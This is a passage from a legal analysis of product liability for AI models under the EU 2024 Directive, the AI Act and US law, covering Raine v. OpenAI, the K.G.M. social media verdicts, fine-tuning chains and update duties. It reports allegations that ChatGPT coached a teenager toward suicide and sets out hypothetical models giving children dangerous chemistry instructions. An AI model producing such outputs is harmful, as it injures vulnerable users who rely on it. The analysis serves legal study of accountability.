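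A test for defects would also need a standard for comparison. A model's medical advice could be compared with advice from doctors or rival models, which also make mistakes, or with no advice at all, which is what many people would otherwise get. A model that looks dangerous compared with a pharmacist could look safe compared with guessing.

Measuring rare errors takes a lot of testing. If a tester asks *n* independent questions and gets no dangerous answers, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 questions with no dangerous answers. An expert can run such a test on published weights for the cost of the computing, but the questions need to resemble what people ask in practice.

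A high error rate may still leave doubt about whether the defect caused a particular injury. Suppose the acceptable rate is one dangerous answer in 1,000, and the model gives three. An acceptable model would have given one of them, so about two thirds are due to the defect. In general, the share due to the defect is (*r* − *a*)/*r*, where *r* is the model's error rate and *a* the acceptable one. If the model gives 1.5 dangerous answers in 1,000, the share is only a third. American claimants usually have to show that a defect more likely than not caused the harm, which on this reasoning requires an error rate more than twice the acceptable one. Courts have used similar reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. A claimant could reply that the whole answer came from a defective model, so its errors shouldn't be divided into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

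American claimants also have to say exactly what is wrong with the design. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, parents brought product liability claims against TikTok and YouTube. A federal magistrate judge in California dismissed them in February 2025 because the parents had not clearly identified the product or the design defect, according to the law firm Dechert. The judge also held that product liability law doesn't cover how the companies moderate content. A complaint that a model is "wrong too often" could fail for similar reasons. A safer complaint would name the type of question, the error rate and the change in training that would have reduced it.

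### Warnings for uses nobody listed

Developers usually describe a model's tests and known weaknesses in a document called a model card, and list forbidden uses in a usage policy. Engineers who build products with the model may read these documents, but someone asking an app about chest pain probably won't, and may not know which model the app uses.

Under Recital 31 of the 2024 Directive, warnings in such documents can't make an otherwise defective product safe, because the test is what the public is entitled to expect. The court must still consider the product's presentation and instructions, so a poor warning could help to make a product defective. American law has moved in the same direction. A comment in the second Restatement suggested that a product was not defective if it carried an adequate warning and was safe for people who followed it, but the third Restatement says that warnings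 generally don't replace a reasonable safer design.

A model card can also help the claimant. If the card records that the model often gets children's doses wrong, the developer can't easily argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

No developer can write a useful warning for every use of a general-purpose model. The warning "This model can make mistakes" applies to every use, so it gives a parent no reason to be especially careful about a child's medicine dose. A list of a thousand specific dangers would be more precise, but few people would read it.

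A model can, however, tailor a warning to the question. A kettle's leaflet has to cover every owner in advance, but a chatbot can tell a user that suddenly stopping the drug they asked about may cause seizures. This is probably the best warning available for uses nobody listed. Training can build the tendency to warn into the weights, so it may survive download, although whoever runs the copy can remove it. The warning also depends on the model handling the danger correctly, and a model that gets the dose wrong may well omit the warning too.

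### *Raine* and *K.G.M.*

*Raine v. OpenAI* may test whether warnings in the conversation are enough. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, filed the case in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached him into suicide. Like the plaintiffs in the other American cases the European Law Institute reviewed, they rely on both strict liability and negligence.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that the boy had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Those messages support OpenAI's case on warnings but could hurt its case on design. If ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and still discussed methods of suicide, the parents can argue that OpenAI should have designed it to end such conversations.

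As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided in *Raine* whether ChatGPT was defective. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. Many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August.

A jury has reached a verdict in a related social media case. K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman, said that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems. Judge Kuhl's 2023 ruling that the platforms were not products affected her case and others. The plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, and they later repleaded failure to warn as a "non product" claim, according to the court's *Ruling on Defendants' Demurrer*.

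In November 2025 the Superior Court of California, County of Los Angeles (2025), allowed K.G.M.'s claim to go to trial. The court found evidence that Instagram features that drew her into compulsive viewing were a substantial factor in the harm. The focus on features mattered because Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Under the jury instructions quoted in AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, the jury could hold the companies liable for features of the platforms' design or operation, such as endless scrolling and autoplay, but not for showing or recommending other people's content.

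The jury found against both companies on 25 March 2026. In the court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to all seven questions, which come down to two findings:

- Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, and this was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
- Meta should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors and that users would not realise this. It failed to warn them adequately when a reasonable operator would have done so, and this too was a substantial factor.

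The *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) follows the same pattern. Neither form required the jury to decide whether a product was defective. *K.G.M.* is weak evidence that judges will apply product liability principles to digital products and AI, though the law firm Hollingsworth LLP sees the March 2026 verdicts as a sign that they will. Another law firm, Armstrong Teasdale (2026), more accurately describes the case as an application of the ordinary duty to act reasonably.

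The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google, which owns YouTube. The jurors also found that both companies acted with malice, oppression or fraud, according to the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*.

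In early June, Kuhl refused to order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for*, 2026), and YouTube filed one on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The appeals could take a long time.

*K.G.M.* will be an imperfect guide to chatbot cases. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its provider has a weaker claim to protection for other people's content. But a chatbot's design is also harder to separate from its content. A jury can consider autoplay without judging any particular video, but a chatbot's flattery is part of what it writes. As *Garcia* showed, a court may accept a claim about an app's features while excluding one about the ideas it expresses.

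A European claimant with injuries like K.G.M.'s could try to sue under the 2024 Directive, which covers medically recognised damage to psychological health but not anxiety or unhappiness less serious than that.

### Proving a defect in the EU

The claimant has the burden of proof, but the provider of a hosted model usually has most of the evidence, including test results, records of similar complaints and perhaps the version that gave the answer. Under Article 9, once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

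The provider may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an easily understood form. The provider can ask the court to protect its trade secrets and can request evidence from the claimant, such as the rest of her conversation. If the provider fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The European Parliament and Council added other presumptions, all of which the provider can rebut. The one for breaking a mandatory safety rule can apply to a product that lacks a legally required means of recording its operation. Three more could help people harmed by a model:

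- **Obvious malfunction.** The European Law Institute notes that this presumption, the one for exploding bottles, requires some idea of what the product should never do. For a kettle, the list is long and uncontroversial. For a general-purpose model it is short, because text that would be alarming in one conversation may be suitable for a novel or a medical lecture. Urging a distressed person to kill himself is one of the clearer examples.
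- **Excessive difficulty.** The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, despite disclosure, and shows that they are likely. Recital 48 names machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty. She need not explain how the AI system works or why its characteristics make the causal link hard to prove.
- **Typical damage.** If the claimant has established a defect and her damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

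The presumption for excessive difficulty will probably be the most useful of these, because many national courts otherwise demand a high degree of probability. But the claimant still needs some evidence that a defect is likely. A single screenshot of a bad answer might make the claim plausible enough for disclosure without meeting that standard.

Someone harmed by downloaded weights can have an expert test the exact file, so she may find it harder to convince the court that proof is excessively difficult. The developer also has less to disclose, since it never saw her conversation. But nobody can quietly replace the file before the trial. She should also keep the software and settings she used, because the same weights can behave differently with different ones.

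Suicide cases also raise a problem of causation, because the user's own act comes between the chatbot's words and the death, and other causes such as bullying may have contributed. The Directive doesn't say when the user's act breaks the causal link. The European Law Institute expects national laws to decide, so families with similar claims could get different results in different countries.

Even if the claimant proves everything, the developer may be able to use the development risk defence in countries that keep it. Under recital 52, the defence depends on whether the most advanced accessible knowledge would have revealed the defect, so the developer's own ignorance is not enough. The relevant period includes any time the product was still under the manufacturer's control, and that time may be much longer for a hosted model than for a published file.

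The judge in the blood case held that the defence doesn't cover a known risk. Doctors had no way to find the infected bags, but they knew that some bags were infected. He therefore rejected an argument similar to one a developer might make, that nobody could have discovered the particular prompt that produced the lethal answer. EU courts don't have to follow an English judgment. If they do, the defence might cover a kind of behaviour that no researcher had ever seen in a model, but not a wrong dose, since developers have known for years that their models sometimes invent facts.

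## Who answers for a model built into other products

If a kettle overheats because of a faulty thermostat that its maker bought from another company, the owner can sue either company. Similarly, most people come across general-purpose models inside products sold by other firms. But a company that makes kettle thermostats knows what they are for, while the developer of a model may never hear of most of the apps that use it. Another firm may also have fine-tuned the weights, so the model inside the app is not quite the one the developer made.

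### Liability along the chain

Article 8 of the European Union's 2024 Directive gives an injured person several possible defendants:

- The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for all of it, including any defective component that it built in or agreed to have built in.
- The manufacturer of such a component is liable too, if the component made the finished product defective.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, is liable as a manufacturer.

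An app company therefore can't defend itself by arguing that it bought the model from someone else and couldn't see inside it.

A company can also become a manufacturer by putting its name on a product. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a coffee machine made by a Philips subsidiary caused a fire in Finland. The EU Court of Justice held that Philips could be liable as a producer because the machine carried its trademark. The ruling concerned the 1985 directive, but the new one uses similar wording. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells it under its own brand is therefore probably a manufacturer, even if it changed the model very little.

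Under Article 11, a component manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. Nobody gives instructions to the developer of an open-weight model, so the developer would have to show that the design was at fault, for example because an app company had put a model meant for adults into a toy.

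The other defence protects people who modify products from liability if the defect relates to a part that the modification didn't affect. A firm that fits a new handle to a kettle is not liable for a defect in the thermostat. Model weights are harder to separate into parts. Ordinary fine-tuning can shift every weight slightly, while a method called low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra numbers that the software adds to them. A literal reading of the defence could protect a firm that used low-rank adaptation but not one that used ordinary fine-tuning, even if the two models behaved identically. It makes more sense to apply the defence according to which behaviour the modification changed.

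If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover all of it from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others under national law. This helps victims, who need only one solvent defendant. It is harder on a small app company that pays in full when the developer's licence disclaims all liability. Article 15 makes such a disclaimer ineffective against the injured person but doesn't cover claims between companies.

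Article 12 expressly allows a manufacturer that builds software into its product to agree not to seek recourse from the software's maker, if that maker is a micro or small enterprise. Under the EU's definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. A start-up that fine-tunes models could qualify, but the leading developers are far too large.

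If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative, which the Directive defines as someone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer. The AI Act requires many foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, which could give victims a defendant in the EU. Developers that qualify for the Act's open-source exemption don't need one, so a person hurt by an app built on one of their models may in practice have to rely on the app company for compensation.

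### Raw materials and designed parts

American courts often ask whether a supplier's part was unsafe in itself or only in the product that someone made from it. Under section 5 of the third Restatement, the seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and so caused the harm.

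Raw materials count as components. According to the Restatement's comments, a basic material such as sand can't have a defective design, though a contaminated batch can be defective.

A federal appeals court applied this reasoning in 1996 to DuPont, which made the Teflon that a company called Vitek used in jaw implants. The implants broke down inside patients. DuPont had told Vitek that it made Teflon for industrial purposes, not medical ones. The court held that DuPont was not liable, because Teflon was safe for many uses and DuPont could not be expected to investigate every product that customers made from it.

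Under two related doctrines, a supplier can sometimes rely on its buyer to warn the people who use a product. The bulk-supplier doctrine, which the highest court in Massachusetts adopted in *Hoffman v. Houghton Chemical* (2001), applies when the buyer is adequately informed and the goods arrive in bulk. A company that delivers solvent by the tanker, for example, can't label the bottles its customer later fills. The sophisticated-intermediary doctrine applies similar reasoning to goods that don't arrive in bulk. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that the supplier must either warn the buyer or sell to one that knows, or should know, of the specific danger, and must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on.

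The comparison with Teflon would help developers, because a model has even more uses, no developer can study every app, and the documentation often tells app companies to run their own tests. But Teflon failed in the implants because it was the wrong material for a jaw, whereas if a model gives a child instructions to mix dangerous chemicals, the danger is in the model's own output. Developers also train chat models to converse with people, including when to refuse and how to respond to someone in distress. They are designing for the final use, even if they don't know which app people will use.

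Responsibility may depend on which version of the model the developer supplies. Many developers publish both a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and a version trained to follow instructions and chat. The base model is closer to a raw material, because it needs more work before the public can use it sensibly. A court could reasonably hold the chat version to a higher standard, since it is closer to a finished part.

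The protection for raw materials is also weaker when the material causes harm directly. In *Ramos v. Brenntag* (2016), a foundry worker alleged that metals and minerals had damaged his lungs while he used them as their suppliers intended. The California Supreme Court allowed his claim to proceed because the alleged injury came from that use, not from someone else's finished product containing the materials. A person who runs downloaded weights at home could make a similar argument.

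The doctrines on warnings fit hosted models better than published weights. A provider with business customers knows who they are and can require them by contract to pass warnings on. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't choose who downloads it, so it would struggle to show that it reasonably relied on anyone in particular to do so. But a hosted provider is more likely to have participated in the design of a customer's product. Publishing general documentation probably doesn't count as participation, but helping a customer write instructions and choose training examples for ten-year-olds might.

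Calling weights a raw material would help developers less in the EU, because the Directive's definitions of product and component both include raw materials. They would still have to argue that the weights were safe enough for a general-purpose component and that the app's design was to blame.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The AI Act separately sets out when a company takes over a provider's duties. These are duties to regulators, but they may also affect who pays compensation. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that screens a few candidates with ChatGPT, which makes the employer a provider even if someone checks the results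 by hand.

Article 25 doesn't mention fine-tuning a general-purpose model. Under Recital 109, whoever modifies a model should have duties only for the modification, such as documenting new training data. Hacker and Holweg concede that the recital could refer only to the original developer, but they think it more likely covers other firms. Otherwise, a firm could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the result, since the original developer may not know about it.

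The Commission's guidelines apply the threshold already mentioned, a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a language model takes roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change *N*, so to reach the threshold a firm has to train on about a third as many tokens as the developer did. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the firm needs 5 trillion. A firm with 100,000 tutoring sessions of 1,000 tokens each has 100 million, and would need 50,000 times as many.

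If a firm can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines instead use a fixed figure of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for other general-purpose models.

The threshold is predictable, but it measures effort rather than danger. Hacker and Holweg object that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in significant and unexpected ways. Other changes, such as new standing instructions or a connection to a database, involve no training. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured check of what might go wrong and who might be hurt. A firm would normally become a provider if it crossed the threshold or found a major new risk.

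| Change to the model | Likely result under Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|
| Connecting it to an ordinary company archive | No new provider |
| Connecting it to a nuclear regulator's files | Possibly a new provider |
| Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data | Usually no new provider |
| Fine-tuning on heavily biased data | New provider |
| Changing the weights to remove refusals | New provider |
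| Training a smaller model to imitate it | Provider of an entirely new model |

This test would catch dangerous changes that the Commission's threshold misses. But while a firm can count its computing power in advance, it may learn only after an accident that it overlooked a consequence in its scan. The firm also does the scan itself and takes on extra duties if it finds something, so an authority would have to check some of the scans for the test to work.

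Hacker and Holweg also argue that a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the Directive if it supplies the modified model. They reason that the Directive adopts the definition of substantial modification in product safety law, and that the AI Act is the most specific product safety law for AI. However, the Act's definition refers to changes that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee, and general-purpose models don't undergo one. A court might therefore use the Directive's fallback definition. Under that definition, the change must be unforeseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment and must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing hazard or increase the risk.

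Fine-tuning could meet this definition with very little computing power. If courts instead used the Commission's threshold, almost no fine-tuner would become a manufacturer by modifying a model. The Commission designed that threshold to assign duties such as keeping documentation, so it seems a poor way to decide who should compensate an injured person. The choice also affects how long people can sue, because a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for claims.

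### A tutoring app and an injured child

Suppose three companies in the EU contribute to a tutoring app. A developer publishes a model's weights as part of its business, so the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software doesn't apply. A tuning firm trains the weights further on science lessons and licenses the new file under its own name. An app company builds that file into the tutoring app, which it sells to parents. A ten-year-old follows the app's instructions to mix two household cleaners as an experiment, and the gas damages her lungs.

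Her expert runs 1,000 similar homework questions through both the original weights and the fine-tuned ones, using the app's instructions and settings each time. If the fault was in the original weights, both versions might give about 40 dangerous answers each. If it was in the fine-tuning, the original might give none and the fine-tuned version about 40.

| | Fault in the original weights | Fault in the fine-tuning |
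|---|---|---|
| App company | Liable | Liable |
| Tuning firm | Probably liable, because it supplied the file under its own name | Liable |
| Developer | Liable if the weights were defective as a general-purpose component | Probably not liable if it proves that the defect arose later |

The girl's claim against the app company is the same either way, so she doesn't need the expert's comparison to win it. The comparison matters more to the companies when they divide the damages between them.

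If the original weights were at fault, the developer would argue that it never offered them for children and that the app company should have added a filter. That argument is weak here, because an adult who mixed the same cleaners would also be hurt. It would be stronger if the model had accurately described an experiment that is safe for a trained adult. The weights might then be safe enough as a general component, and the app might be defective because of its design.

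The tuning firm probably can't use the defence for people who modify products, even though the comparison shows that its training made no difference. That defence covers only firms that are liable because they modified a product, and the tuning firm is probably a manufacturer in its own right. It may therefore have to pay and then seek the money from the developer.

If the fine-tuning was at fault, perhaps because the firm trained the model always to give an encouraging and complete answer, the developer can argue that the defect arose later. The girl's lawyers could reply that the original safeguards were too fragile, and the expert could test this by fine-tuning fresh copies on other ordinary lessons. The original weights would look defective if nearly all the copies became dangerous, but the developer should win if only the tuning firm's lessons had this effect. The lawyers could also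 argue that a licence permitting fine-tuning keeps the changes within the developer's control, which would remove its defence.

Hacker and Holweg recommend much the same comparison. They would hold only the firm that modified the model liable if the original doesn't produce the harmful output to a statistically significant degree, and both firms liable if both contributed. Suppose the original gave 10 dangerous answers and the tuned version 40. The girl could still recover full compensation from either firm. When the firms divided that compensation between themselves, a court might attribute a quarter of the damage to the developer, though national law may divide it differently.

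Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models to make the comparison possible for hosted models too. If a developer hadn't deposited its model, courts would presume that the original was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. Hacker and Holweg accept that this presumption would need new legislation.

The comparison won't help the app company much if it can't collect from the tuning firm, which may be small enough to have obtained a waiver or may be insolvent. The app company could then bear the whole cost of a fault it didn't create.

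### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would set federal rules for this kind of chain. Senator Josh Hawley, who introduced it with Senator Dick Durbin, compared AI to a defective toy car, saying parents can sue the manufacturer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. The comparison is reasonable for a company that makes its own model and sells its own chatbot. It doesn't settle whom to sue when one company sells the product and another supplied the model inside it.

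The bill puts most of the liability on developers. They would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, and broken express promises. They would also be liable, without proof of carelessness, for products that were defective and unreasonably dangerous when distributed. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury and some emotional distress, so it is broader than the Directive.

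A deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates an AI system for itself or for others, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was a party, within the court's jurisdiction and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer could have to take its place, and could then try to recover its costs.

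In an American version of the tutoring case, if the fault was in the original weights, the developer would have to pay and the app company would be dismissed from the case. Under the Directive, both would stay in the case. If the developer was abroad and beyond a US court's reach, the app company would face full liability. The bill is meant to reduce that risk by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers.

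Liability for a fault in the fine-tuning is harder to assign. The bill defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that changes the system's purpose, use, function or design. Developers of open-weight models usually authorise fine-tuning, so the tuning firm could argue that it made no substantial modification. But the bill also counts anyone who designs a system as a developer, and its definition of design includes fine-tuning, so a court could hold the tuning firm liable as a developer.

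The bill also gives developers a reason to state what their models are for. A use the developer intended would not count as misuse or as a substantial modification. If the developer named no use, the court would infer one from the target market and how the developer distributed the system. Weights offered free to everyone for any purpose might then have almost no unintended uses, which would leave more of the liability with the developer.

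The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, says this could raise concerns about due process and fairness.

Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. As of late August 2026, PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, listed two more cosponsors, Peter Welch and Angus King, but no roll-call votes. The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so someone else would then have to reintroduce it.

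Hawley is still pressing for liability, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House at a hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His bill with Senator Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

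A New Jersey bill could hold chatbot providers liable even if they had taken all reasonable care and had not supplied the chatbot directly to the user. The bill was in a state assembly committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026).

### Who is better placed to prevent the harm

The main argument for holding the developer liable is that it can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. Hacker and Holweg point out that one company can act at the source instead of a thousand acting separately. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* that the firm that deals with the customer may also not know about the fault or be able to fix it. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Engler and Renda (2022) raised a similar concern that, under an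 early draft of the AI Act, a company that commissioned a system from a contractor would have taken on the provider's duties for something it might not fully understand.

Engler and Renda also wanted the Act to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on models they could reach only through a programming interface, because companies could not fully observe or control such models. This reasoning supports publishing weights, at least where the company has the skill to test and change them.

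The argument for holding the downstream firm liable is that it knows how the model is used. The app company knows that its customers are children, and it knows what they study and whether a parent is in the room. Kretschmer and colleagues add that heavy liability for developers could favour large companies, which can bear the legal risk more easily. It could also push development towards uses where someone else bears that risk. For open-source models, they would place liability first on the firm that adapts the model for a specific purpose.

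More generally, they would divide liability according to the source of the problem and whether the system keeps changing after release. In a car park that reads number plates, for example, the developer should update the system if a country changes its plates, while the operator should guard against drivers with fake ones. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, developer and deployer should share liability for attempts to manipulate it. This approach works well for the car park because everyone knows what the system is supposed to do, but less well for a general-purpose model's unplanned abilities, where neither company may have been well placed to prevent the harm. *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell, 2025) identifies such abilities as a difficulty for liability.

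Whether the developer or the app companies can fix a fault more cheaply depends on how many apps it affects. Suppose 1,000 apps run on a model, retraining it would cost the developer €2 million, and a filter would cost each app company €10,000. If the fault endangers users of every app, as advice to mix dangerous cleaners would, filters would cost €10 million in total, so the developer should fix the model. If the fault matters only in 30 apps for children, as with a frank answer that suits adults, filters would cost €300,000, and retraining might make the model less useful in the other 970.

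Joint liability avoids making the victim work this out, which is a good reason to prefer the Directive's approach to the AI LEAD Act's dismissal rule. But it gives the developer an incentive to fix its model only if the app company can recover from the developer what it has paid. A large developer can often dictate terms to a small customer, and someone who downloads free weights usually can't negotiate at all. Kretschmer and colleagues propose barring developers from using contracts to pass the duty to correct unlawful outputs down the supply chain, and the AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable between developers and deployers. The Directive has no equivalent rule, so a developer's standard terms could leave the app company paying for faults that only the developer could have fixed.

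## Control after release and the duty to update

Product liability law judges a product by the safety the public was entitled to expect at a fixed moment. For a kettle, this is normally the day the maker first supplied it. A kettle from 2010 may lack a safety feature that every new kettle has today, and if courts judged it by today's expectations, the standard would keep rising long after the maker could do anything about it. Software makers can often change their products years after supplying them, so the 2024 Directive allows a later moment.

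### What counts as control

Under Article 7(2)(e), the later moment is when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another firm. Its control also covers components, updates and modifications that it supplies or makes, or authorises others to supply or make.

Under recital 18, a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone else's component merely by making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. Many open-weight licences go further and expressly permit changes. If that counts as authorisation, a developer could be liable for a stranger's removal of its model's safeguards, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

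### Faulty updates and missing updates

Article 11(2) limits the defence that a defect probably arose after the manufacturer placed the product on the market. The defence fails if the defect is due to one of four things within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
- software, including an update
- the lack of an update needed to maintain safety
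- a substantial modification

Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app, although the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If the app later becomes defective and causes damage, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker.

Article 11(2) refers to safety in general, so its rule on missing updates also covers dangers outside cybersecurity, such as outdated medical advice. A developer might argue otherwise because Recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, but a recital can't narrow the article.

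The same recital states that the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. But a company that issues none loses a defence and may have to pay compensation if someone gets hurt.

A duty to update can come from other laws. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deal with security vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act will not apply to many models, because it generally excludes software that users only access remotely and most free open-source software. If a manufacturer breaches the Act for paid weights that it covers, a court could presume that the weights are defective.

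Manufacturers can stop fixing an old version once users can upgrade to the latest one for free and without additional costs, according to the technology company Star (2026). Time spent testing the upgrade doesn't count as an additional cost, but having to buy new hardware does. So if a developer fixed a weakness only in a new model that was too large to run on its customers' chips, it might have to keep fixing the old model.

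Under recital 51, a manufacturer is not liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it. This exemption doesn't cover a defect that was there from the start. Suppose the owner of a smart heater ignores an update and the heater burns a guest. If the heater was safe when sold and needed the update only because of a new security threat, the manufacturer is probably not liable. If the heater was defective when sold, the manufacturer owes the guest full compensation, though it might owe less if the owner had been burned instead, because the owner was negligent.

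### A hosted model that changes every week

The provider of a hosted model keeps control of it for as long as the provider runs it. Suppose that in 2027 a chatbot tells users that two medicines are safe to take together, which is what doctors believe at the time. In 2028 researchers discover that the combination damages the heart, but the chatbot keeps giving the old answer. The provider can't defend itself by saying the answer was correct at launch, because it could have updated the model.

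The exception for owners who don't install updates rarely helps such a provider, because the provider installs them itself. Some providers let business customers stay on an older version. A customer that refuses to upgrade looks a little like the heater owner, but the provider still runs the old version on its own servers and could stop offering it.

Correcting a model is not an admission that the earlier version was defective. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and this rule also covers updates. If it didn't, providers would have a reason to delay corrections. A claimant can still use the correction alongside other evidence, for instance to show that the provider knew about the danger.

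### Whether the developer still controls downloaded weights

It is much less clear whether a developer controls weights that people have already downloaded.

The argument that control continues rests on the wording of Article 4(5), which requires only an ability to supply updates. A developer can publish a corrected file on the page where it published the original, or publish just the differences between the two. Users of ordinary programs can also refuse updates, and recital 51 excuses the manufacturer when they do. That exception would hardly be necessary if control ended whenever users could refuse.

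The argument that control ended at release relies on recital 19, which covers a manufacturer that "retains the ability" to supply updates. That phrase arguably implies some working connection to the product. The developer usually doesn't know who has copies, and the file doesn't check for new versions. Many users have fine-tuned or compressed their copies, so a correction to the original may not work on them. A court might also see a retrained file as a new product rather than an update. And if being able to publish a file counts as control, hardly any software company would lose control before it closed down.

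The argument for continuing control seems stronger, because the definition refers to supplying updates, not installing them. A company that announces the end of support would probably still have control, since it may still be able to issue updates. But the announcement could affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect from an old model, because recital 30 makes a product's expected lifespan relevant. No court has had to apply the definition yet, because the Directive is only now taking effect.

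The table compares the results when the model's behaviour is dangerous enough to count as a defect and the country keeps the development risk defence.

| What happened | Hosted model | Downloaded weights, if control continues | Downloaded weights, if control ended at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defect existed at release, and experts could have found it | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| The defect existed at release, but nobody could have found it until a year later | Liable for injuries after that | Probably liable for injuries after that | Not liable |
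| The model became unsafe later, and the developer published no correction | Liable | Probably liable | Not liable |
| The model became unsafe later, and the user ignored a published correction | Rarely arises | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| A correction introduced a new defect | Liable | Liable to people who installed it | Probably liable to people who installed it |

The two views of downloaded weights give different results only in the second and third rows. In the last row, the developer is probably liable under both views because it supplied the faulty correction.

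### The incentive to give up control

If control ends at release, a developer can reduce its liability by giving up the ability to correct its model. Two companies could offer identical models that give the same outdated advice about the two medicines. The company that hosts its model would have to correct the advice or risk paying compensation, while the one that published its weights could leave the advice uncorrected without that risk. Perversely, an open-weight developer that built a tool to alert users and update their copies might keep control, and so take on more liability than one that never contacted its users again.

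Few companies probably publish weights just to avoid liability, since publishing means giving up income from hosting. But liability could influence smaller decisions, such as whether to build an update tool.

Developers might say it is unfair to make them pay for copies they can't reach. But if their control continues after release, they are probably not liable to people who ignore a published correction, at least for dangers that arose later. Their objection is stronger if nobody knows how to correct the fault. A hosting provider could then switch the model off, in effect recalling it remotely, but the developer of downloaded weights could only warn people. It is also unclear whether posting a corrected file is enough to "supply" an update to users who never hear about it.

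A better objection is that developers gain fairly little by giving up control. Downloaded weights don't change by themselves, so most of their dangerous behaviour was there at release, and the developer can be liable for it without keeping any control. A court could also expect more care before an irreversible release. The European Commission similarly says that providers of models with systemic risk under the AI Act may need to assess and reduce the risks before an open release, because safety measures may be harder to apply afterwards.

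But the reward is larger for dangers that nobody could have found before release, which are probably more common in models than in most products.

### When a copyable file is placed on the market

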